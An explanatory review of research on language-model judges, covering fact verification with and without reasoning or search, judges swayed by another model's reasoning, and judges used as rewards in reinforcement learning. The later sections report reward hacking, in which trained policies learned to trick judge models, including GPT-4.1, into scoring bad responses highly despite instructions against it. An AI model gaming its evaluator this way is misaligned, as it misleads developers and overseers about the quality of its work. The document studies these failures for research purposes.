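Reasoning can help when the judge compares the claim with the evidence. In an example from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), the claim is that water boils at 100°C and the document gives the temperature as 212°F. A 7-billion-parameter verifier found no support for the claim, but a 1-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before its verdict correctly found support.

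The final score is often factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number checked. Mistakes about individual claims can distort it. If 90% of an answer's claims are true and the judge is wrong about 15% of claims at random, the measured precision would be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%, and about three in five of the rejected claims would be true.

A judge that compared two answers by precision alone would also tend to prefer the shorter one. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of GPT-4o's biographies at different lengths. It fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model exhausted its more reliable knowledge.

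### What has replaced SAFE

Zhao and colleagues also tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access had checked the claims, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5% of them. Without parallel processing, SAFE took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, partly because it searches up to five times for each claim.

Their own method, BAFE, checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google once if the page does not support the claim. It agreed with people on 89.3% of the claims, took 7.2 minutes and cost $0.07. The researchers suggest that a full page gives more context than search snippets, and that repeated searches mostly return duplicates or distracting material. If so, better evidence helped more than additional evidence. But they tested only biographies, a subject that Wikipedia covers well.

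No single method has taken SAFE's place. Its successors change different steps:

- VeriScore extracts only claims that a judge can verify. SAFE instead drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an argument by Song and colleagues that this also removes many verifiable ones.
- VeriFact uses extra context to recover facts lost when the answer is split. Compared with lists of facts that people had prepared, SAFE missed 1.22 facts on average and VeriFact missed 0.76, according to *VeriFact* (2025).
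- FaStFact skips the search for some claims if the model is already confident about them, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. This saves time, but a confident false belief could then go unchecked.
- VeriFastScore retrieves search results for each sentence, then extracts and verifies all the claims in a single call to a trained model. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents this as a faster alternative to separate calls for every claim.

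### Reasoning about supplied documents

When a judge already has the documents, search no longer affects the comparison between judging with and without reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested several models on checking claims against documents from 11 datasets. Llama 3.3 averaged 76.2, while the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning averaged 80.6 and scored higher on ten of the datasets. For Qwen2.5-32B, the same kind of training raised the average only from 81.4 to 82.6, and the score fell on six datasets.

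The results for OpenAI's models are also mixed. GPT-4o averaged 83.7, while o1 and o3-mini, which both think before answering, averaged 84.4 and 87.0. All these pairs suggest a modest benefit from reasoning, but they don't isolate it because the models also differ in training.

*ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a 1-billion-parameter verifier trained on examples of reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 78.1%. Removing the reasoning step lowered this by 20.6 points to about 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The version without reasoning had apparently barely learned the task, so the gap may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, as a weak label-only baseline probably did for GuardReasoner. Prompting the base model, which had not had this training, to reason step by step made it less accurate.

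The tests may also require too little reasoning to show whether thinking helps. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* points out that verifiers come close to human accuracy on these benchmarks, yet still fail in practice on claims that require calculation or evidence from several sentences. Thinking should help most with those claims.

A judge that checks a claim against a source can still be wrong if the source is wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether three Claude models and Qwen3-32B notice bad evidence, with thinking on and off. A source with impossible statistics influenced every model almost as much as one with valid statistics, as long as its description of the method sounded plausible. The difference was at most 0.03 on the paper's scale of influence, with thinking on or off. The models could presumably have found some of these errors by working through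 the numbers, but thinking did not lead them to do so.

### Longer thinking on knowledge questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 thinking models on factual questions without giving them access to sources. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflect what people commonly look up. They also used 824 questions from FRAMES, which often require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

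The researchers had each model reason at increasing length. At high effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. Most other models also gained little or nothing. The clearest exceptions were two Gemini models, whose smallest thinking budgets had cut off their reasoning before it finished.

Some models also gave more wrong answers, which the researchers call hallucinations. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Most of these increases came from questions that the models had declined to answer at lower effort, including 95% of the new wrong answers for gpt-oss-20b.

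Turning thinking on helped much more than extending it. The table shows percentage accuracy with thinking off (or at GPT-5's minimal setting), then with a small amount of thinking.

| Model | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 41.4 | 14.6 / 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 22.1 | 22.0 / 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 22.4 | 16.9 / 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 25.9 | 50.4 / 52.8 |
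| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 3.3 | 8.3 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 / 3.4 | 8.6 / 18.3 |

GPT-5 gained partly because it declined fewer questions, but its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it answered also rose, from 45% to 74%. A few hundred tokens of thinking apparently helped it recall or combine facts it already had. The Qwen models had learned so few of the SimpleQA answers that there was little to recall.

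### How far this applies to judges

Unlike a model answering a question, a judge is given a proposed answer, which may be easier to recognise as right than to recall unaided. A pairwise judge must also choose one response, so thinking cannot increase the number of items it attempts. Thinking could increase that number for a judge that is allowed to reply "not enough information".

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also prove a limit on accuracy that is much weaker for judges. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and I measures how much the trained model contains about which one is right. Then, however long the model thinks,

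P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time. A judge choosing between two responses would be right half the time by guessing. For that judge, m is 2 and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the result puts no limit on its accuracy.

The study's main finding probably carries over, since both tasks draw on the same stored knowledge. It fits the results of Zhang and colleagues on JudgeBench, where thinking helped judges little on knowledge questions, and the rubric experiments, where raising a judge's effort above its default had almost no effect.

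Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions with thinking off and on. Thinking corrected some answers and made others wrong, often when the model seemed to have the right fact but low confidence in it.

In one of Zhao, Hooi and Ng's examples, gpt-oss-20b wrote in its reasoning that an event was "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong date. A judge might be more prone to this error because it reads a proposed answer before it starts thinking, and could invent support for that answer. The researchers did not test this.

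On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared proportionally earlier in longer chains, 17% of the way through at high effort and 46% at low effort. This is weak evidence that the model settled on it sooner. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so their 17% point would usually come later in the text than the 46% point of a low-effort chain.

### Thinking and search in the same experiment

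*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full comparison. It tested 15 models on 6,137 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they did not have enough information.

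The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version with and without web search. They also ran every model with and without the six summaries of PolitiFact articles that a separate system picked as most similar to the claim. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, which ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's scores with web search come from a separate search version of the model.

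| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| o1, thinking | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini, thinking | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |

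Search tripled GPT-4o's score, and thinking made a much smaller difference in every comparison. Scores without sources were low partly because the labels are hard to predict. A model may correctly classify a claim as misleading and still fail to predict whether PolitiFact called it "half true" or "mostly false".

For Gemini, neither thinking nor search helped, and the combination scored lowest. But without the summaries, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 search-enabled answers, and the thinking version gave none. The search tool apparently did not work well, so these results don't show what thinking adds to a good one.

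Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the summaries are not a fair test of reasoning either. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a model mostly had to find it and copy the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their results support the view that access matters, but a model that copies a verdict has little need to reason. GPT-4o with search had a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. A judge checking a new chatbot answer will rarely find a published verdict on it.

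Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on a task closer to ordinary judging. They generated pairs of long factual answers with GPT-4o mini, inserted errors into one answer of each pair, and asked judges to pick the better answer. One group of judges had a search tool based on SAFE. The researchers left out SAFE's relevance check because any false statement could matter when comparing answers.

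With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the answer without inserted errors 63% of the time. Adding the search tool raised this to 81%. When a longer prompt asked GPT-4o to write its own answer before choosing, it was correct 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it. People who expressed a preference chose correctly 77% of the time.

Writing its own answer apparently helped GPT-4o recall many of the facts it otherwise had to look up. Writing an answer is not extended thinking, however, and the two prompts also differed in other ways. The study also does not show how a judge performs when it both writes an answer and searches, because whenever the search tool ran, the same final step chose the winner regardless of the original prompt. The 80% and 81% therefore come from almost the same system.

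The clearest evidence that thinking and search work well together comes from question answering. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave GPT-5 mini 200 difficult research questions at different effort levels. With a search tool, more effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

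More effort may have led the model to search more often, so some of the gain could come from extra evidence. A similar test for judges would give them the same documents, none containing a verdict, and change only the amount of thinking.

### Judges that read another model's reasoning

A judge can also receive text that looks like evidence but contains none, such as the chain of thought of the model that answered the question. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how seeing this reasoning along with the answer affects judges' verdicts. The judges did not do any reasoning of their own before giving a verdict.

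Each judge had to say whether it was certain that an answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that were right, first without the answering model's reasoning and then with it. The test used 500 single-fact questions from Natural Questions and 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require several facts.

| Judge | Natural Questions, answers by Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
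|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 / 33.2 | 59.2 / 44.6 | 75.8 / 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 / 74.0 | 78.8 / 78.4 | 88.0 / 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 / 76.2 | 78.6 / 76.8 | 80.4 / 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 / 84.0 | 84.6 / 78.4 | 90.0 / 55.8 |

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers on Natural Questions were correct. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% of them if it saw only the answer and 88.0% if it also saw the reasoning behind it. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was. The reference answer was Lisa Stelly, but weak judges accepted Qwen3-8B's answer, Amanda Kessel, after reading its reasoning, which described her as a fan involved in the video.

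Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of the reasoning on Natural Questions. A chain sometimes contains signs that the answer is wrong. For example, when Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, its reasoning also mentioned that some sources give 1957, the reference answer. But Sonnet's agreement did not improve for answers from larger Qwen models. It stayed at 77.2% for Qwen3-14B's answers and fell from 73.0% to 70.4% for Qwen3-32B's.

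On HotpotQA, the reasoning made Sonnet too strict. It rejected correct answers on 21.8% of all questions, up from 6.0%, even though only 26.6% of the answers were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 73.4% of the time, not far below Sonnet's 78.4%. The prompt may have contributed, because it told judges to reply "uncertain" unless they were sure, and reasoning that raises many doubts could easily make them less sure.

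DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled even the strong judges. Sonnet's agreement fell by 34 points, and it wrongly accepted answers on 33.8% of the questions, up from 6.2%. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Reasoning from a better model may therefore be more likely to mislead a judge that cannot check the facts.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers when the reasoning was left alone, 39.2% when the sentences came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the start. Since the answers were the same in each case, much of the difference came from how smoothly the reasoning read.

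## Reasoning judges as the reward in training other models

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learns to write whatever earns high scores, including outputs that the judge overrates. A judge that does well on a fixed test may therefore be a poor source of reward. Two 2026 studies trained policies on the scores of judges with and without reasoning and reached opposite results about which judges worked better. Another language model graded the policies in both studies, so neither shows which judges lead to outputs that people prefer.

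### Why accuracy on a test can mislead

A benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. During training, the judge scores only the current policy's responses, which change as the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can be misleading if the policy's responses are very different from those in the benchmark.

The policy's responses also move in a particular direction, towards whatever the judge scores highly. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, that discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as. If r(y) is the reward for a response y, the best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

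(probability before training) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose one response in 100,000 has a flaw that makes the judge score it 3 points above all the others. With β = 0.2, training could multiply the odds of that flaw by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and 97% of the policy's responses would then have it. A benchmark of 2,000 pairs would have only a 4% chance of containing such a response, so two judges could have the same measured accuracy even if only one had this weakness. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward this way without getting better at the task.

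Using a judge to pick the best of several responses is less risky, because the model that writes them doesn't change. With 16 candidates per prompt, the flawed response in the example would turn up for about one prompt in 6,250. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a good guide to how well a reward model picked the best response, but was necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to repeat a successful reward model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of just taking the highest-scoring model.

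Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

### A language model in place of human graders

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge more useful in training. They used GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort as a stand-in for human judgment. It supplied the labels for training smaller judges and later graded the policies, so both stages used the same standard.

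1. The reference judge scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's chain of thought along with its score, then went through reinforcement learning.
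3. Each judge supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For every prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and training made those with above-average scores more likely.
4. As training went on, both the judge used in training and the reference judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage for reasoning judges, the reward for a score in the valid range was

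1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

so a judge that was off by two points still earned 0.95. Liu and colleagues found that this stage mainly fixed formatting. It cut the share of unusable outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%. Most of what these judges learned about grading therefore came from imitating the reference judge's reasoning.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

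Before this training, the Qwen3 models generally agreed better with the reference judge when they reasoned, except for the 1.7B model, which often skipped its thinking. Training made the gap much smaller. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement (Krippendorff's alpha times 100), the 4B judge scored 87.00 without reasoning and 85.94 with it, and the 8B judge scored 87.83 without reasoning and 88.73 with it. The test had only 738 examples, so differences of about a point mean little. A developer who looked only at these results would have no reason to use a reasoning judge.

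Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned almost the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, but the reference judge's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell. Larger judges led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even a 14B judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also failed to prevent it at any of the four weights the researchers tried.

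Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest score from those judges, but this time the reference judge's scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge still declined, though they reached a higher peak and declined less than those trained on the non-reasoning 1.7B judge.

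### Which parts of the judge's training mattered

Liu and colleagues then varied how they trained the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge, alongside the reference judge's later scores for the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 87.00 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, no reasoning | 87.83 | Rose, then fell |
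| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Stayed low despite high rewards in training |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Stayed low despite high rewards in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Stayed low despite high rewards in training |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Worst of the three effort levels |
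| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 88.73 or 89.34 | Kept rising to a high level |

The paper gives two figures for the last judge, 88.73 in the main comparison and 89.34 in the later experiments.

The judges in the "reinforcement learning only" rows reasoned before scoring but had never seen the reference judge's reasoning. At 4B, leaving out the imitation stage lowered agreement by less than a point but reversed the outcome of training. Reasoning alone can't explain why the main reasoning judges did so well. Using an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, with thinking on and no training on the reference judge's scores, also led to very little improvement.

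In the rubric experiment, the reference judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge used it both when learning to grade and when training the policies. The non-reasoning judge with these criteria had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. This is the study's clearest case of a judge that did well when tested but poorly as a reward.

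The effort experiment is harder to interpret. The reasoning chains averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high, and agreement rose with length. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000. However, the 8B judge at medium effort and the 4B judge at high effort had almost identical agreement, yet policies trained with the 4B judge got higher reference scores. Something other than agreement must explain the difference, perhaps the longer reasoning itself or the fact that a longer chain gives the judge more of the reference judge's reasoning to imitate.

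Finally, the researchers trained 8B judges to compare two responses. A response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat. Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 judgments, while scoring each response separately takes eight, so they tried this only with the Llama policy. The judges matched the reference judge's choice 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. As before, according to the reference judge, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well against GPT-4o's responses, while the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked its reward.

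### What the high scores meant

The researchers read the outputs and found that the high-scoring policies had learned to trick the reference judge and other language-model judges into giving bad responses high marks.

The reference judge already had instructions to treat any output designed to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, but the scores stayed high. The problem also appeared on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' responses with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The Llama policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The two Qwen policies scored lower.

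These findings change the meaning of the main result. The reference judge's scores fell for policies trained with non-reasoning judges because it could recognise what was wrong with them, but rose for policies trained with reasoning judges because it missed their flaws. A developer who used a stronger judge to check on training would have caught only the problem with the non-reasoning judges.

One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges copied the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that fooled one tended to fool the other. A judge that learns only from the scores is more likely to have weaknesses that the reference judge doesn't share. The failures without the imitation stage and the better results with longer chains both fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues instead take the importance of the imitation stage as a sign that judges need detailed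 supervision of their reasoning as well as correct scores. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train the judges, so some blind spots seem to be common to many language models.

Researchers could test this by training reasoning judges on a different model's chains of thought, keeping only those that end in the reference judge's score. If policies trained against these judges then scored poorly with the reference judge, shared blind spots would be the better explanation. Having people grade the policies at several stages would also help, because the slow improvement before step 700 may have been genuine, and the published deceptive example comes from step 1,100.

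The study therefore supports the claim that a small judge can be a good substitute for a larger one in training if it has learned the larger judge's reasoning. It does not establish the broader claim that reasoning judges are better supervisors. If the larger judge has a serious weakness, the policy may learn to exploit it.

### The opposite ranking in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, made a similar comparison with short stories from LitBench. Their reference judge was a 32B Qwen3 model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories to predict which had more upvotes, and it was right on 79% of another 1,000 pairs. It then labelled more pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned the labels directly, while the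 thinking judges learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the right verdict and no example reasoning to copy.

On the fixed test, thinking judges were more accurate at every size. In LitBench, a judge that reasoned did worse, but it had learned by copying GPT-4.1's explanations. When Raychev and colleagues had a 4B judge copy the reasoning of an untrained 32B model, it matched the reference judge on only 64.7% of pairs. Reinforcement learning brought the same model to 83.2%. The labels in this experiment came from a model rather than from readers, but the contrast suggests that copying another model's reasoning was at least part of the reason the LitBench judge did worse.

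The researchers trained each policy by having it write two stories for each prompt. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and if its verdicts did not cancel out, the researchers updated the policy to make the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. They then used the reference judge's comparisons to give each policy an Elo rating. The larger the gap between two policies' ratings, the more likely the higher-rated one is to win a comparison. The table shows the best rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the best reached with a thinking judge.

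| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained on answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 126 points over all eight. At that gap, the reference judge would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they cover uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs. Policies trained on thinking judges also lost more of their gains, ending an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

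More accurate judges did not always train better policies, even among thinking judges. A 4B judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between steps 250 and 300 of its own training, but the earlier version produced a higher-rated policy. Judge size was a more reliable advantage than accuracy. With a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge did best of all, although among thinking judges the 8B version slightly beat the 14B.

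Two findings give good reason to doubt that the higher-rated stories were better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line. And when a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 (52.5%), which is well within what chance would produce.

The reference judge may also have favoured the policies trained with the answer-only judges because it resembled those judges. All of them were Qwen3 models trained in the same way to give an immediate verdict. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is nearly the reverse of the problem in the other study.

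| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Reference judge | Reasons first | Answers immediately |
| How the reasoning judges learned to reason | From the reference judge's chains, then reinforcement | Reinforcement alone |
| More accurate on the fixed test | Little difference | Reasoning judges |
| Policies the reference judge rated higher | Those of the reasoning judges | Mostly those of the answer-only judges |

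In each study, the reference judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the judges most like itself. That could explain both results even if reasoning had no consistent effect on a judge's value in training. This explanation is only plausible, because the studies also used different tasks and training algorithms, but it means neither result is enough to establish how reasoning affects that value.

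### Other evidence, and what people thought

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and OctoThinker models with a thinking language model as the reward model. It reports better results than training with scalar reward models or rule-based answer checkers, in mathematics and physics and on two open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The gains in mathematics and physics are stronger evidence, because the answers there don't depend on a judge's opinion. Language models choose the winners on the open-ended benchmarks, and the Llama policies above show how misleading an Arena-Hard score can be. The comparison with scalar reward models also doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

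Thinking has shown no clear advantage when graders use detailed rubrics. In the medical experiment by Zhou and colleagues, policies trained with the thinking grader and with the largest non-thinking grader got the same HealthBench score. A language model graded those policies too, but it had specific criteria to check, which should make it harder for a policy to score well with a bad answer.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues asked people to rate the policies' responses, although Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy themselves. LitBench came closer by having crowd workers compare the stories that a reward model had ranked highest and lowest. But choosing among finished stories tests a judge far less severely than training does.

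Reasoning judges also increase the compute needed for training. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the strongest judges gain accuracy by repeatedly writing long critiques, which uses a large share of the compute in each training step. The paper argues that rewards should instead be calibrated, so that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct, and should stay calibrated as the policy changes.

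That last condition would rule out the non-reasoning judges whose scores approached 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. With it, a developer would catch the deceptive policies only by checking the scores against something other than the reference judge, such as human grades of the policy's latest outputs.
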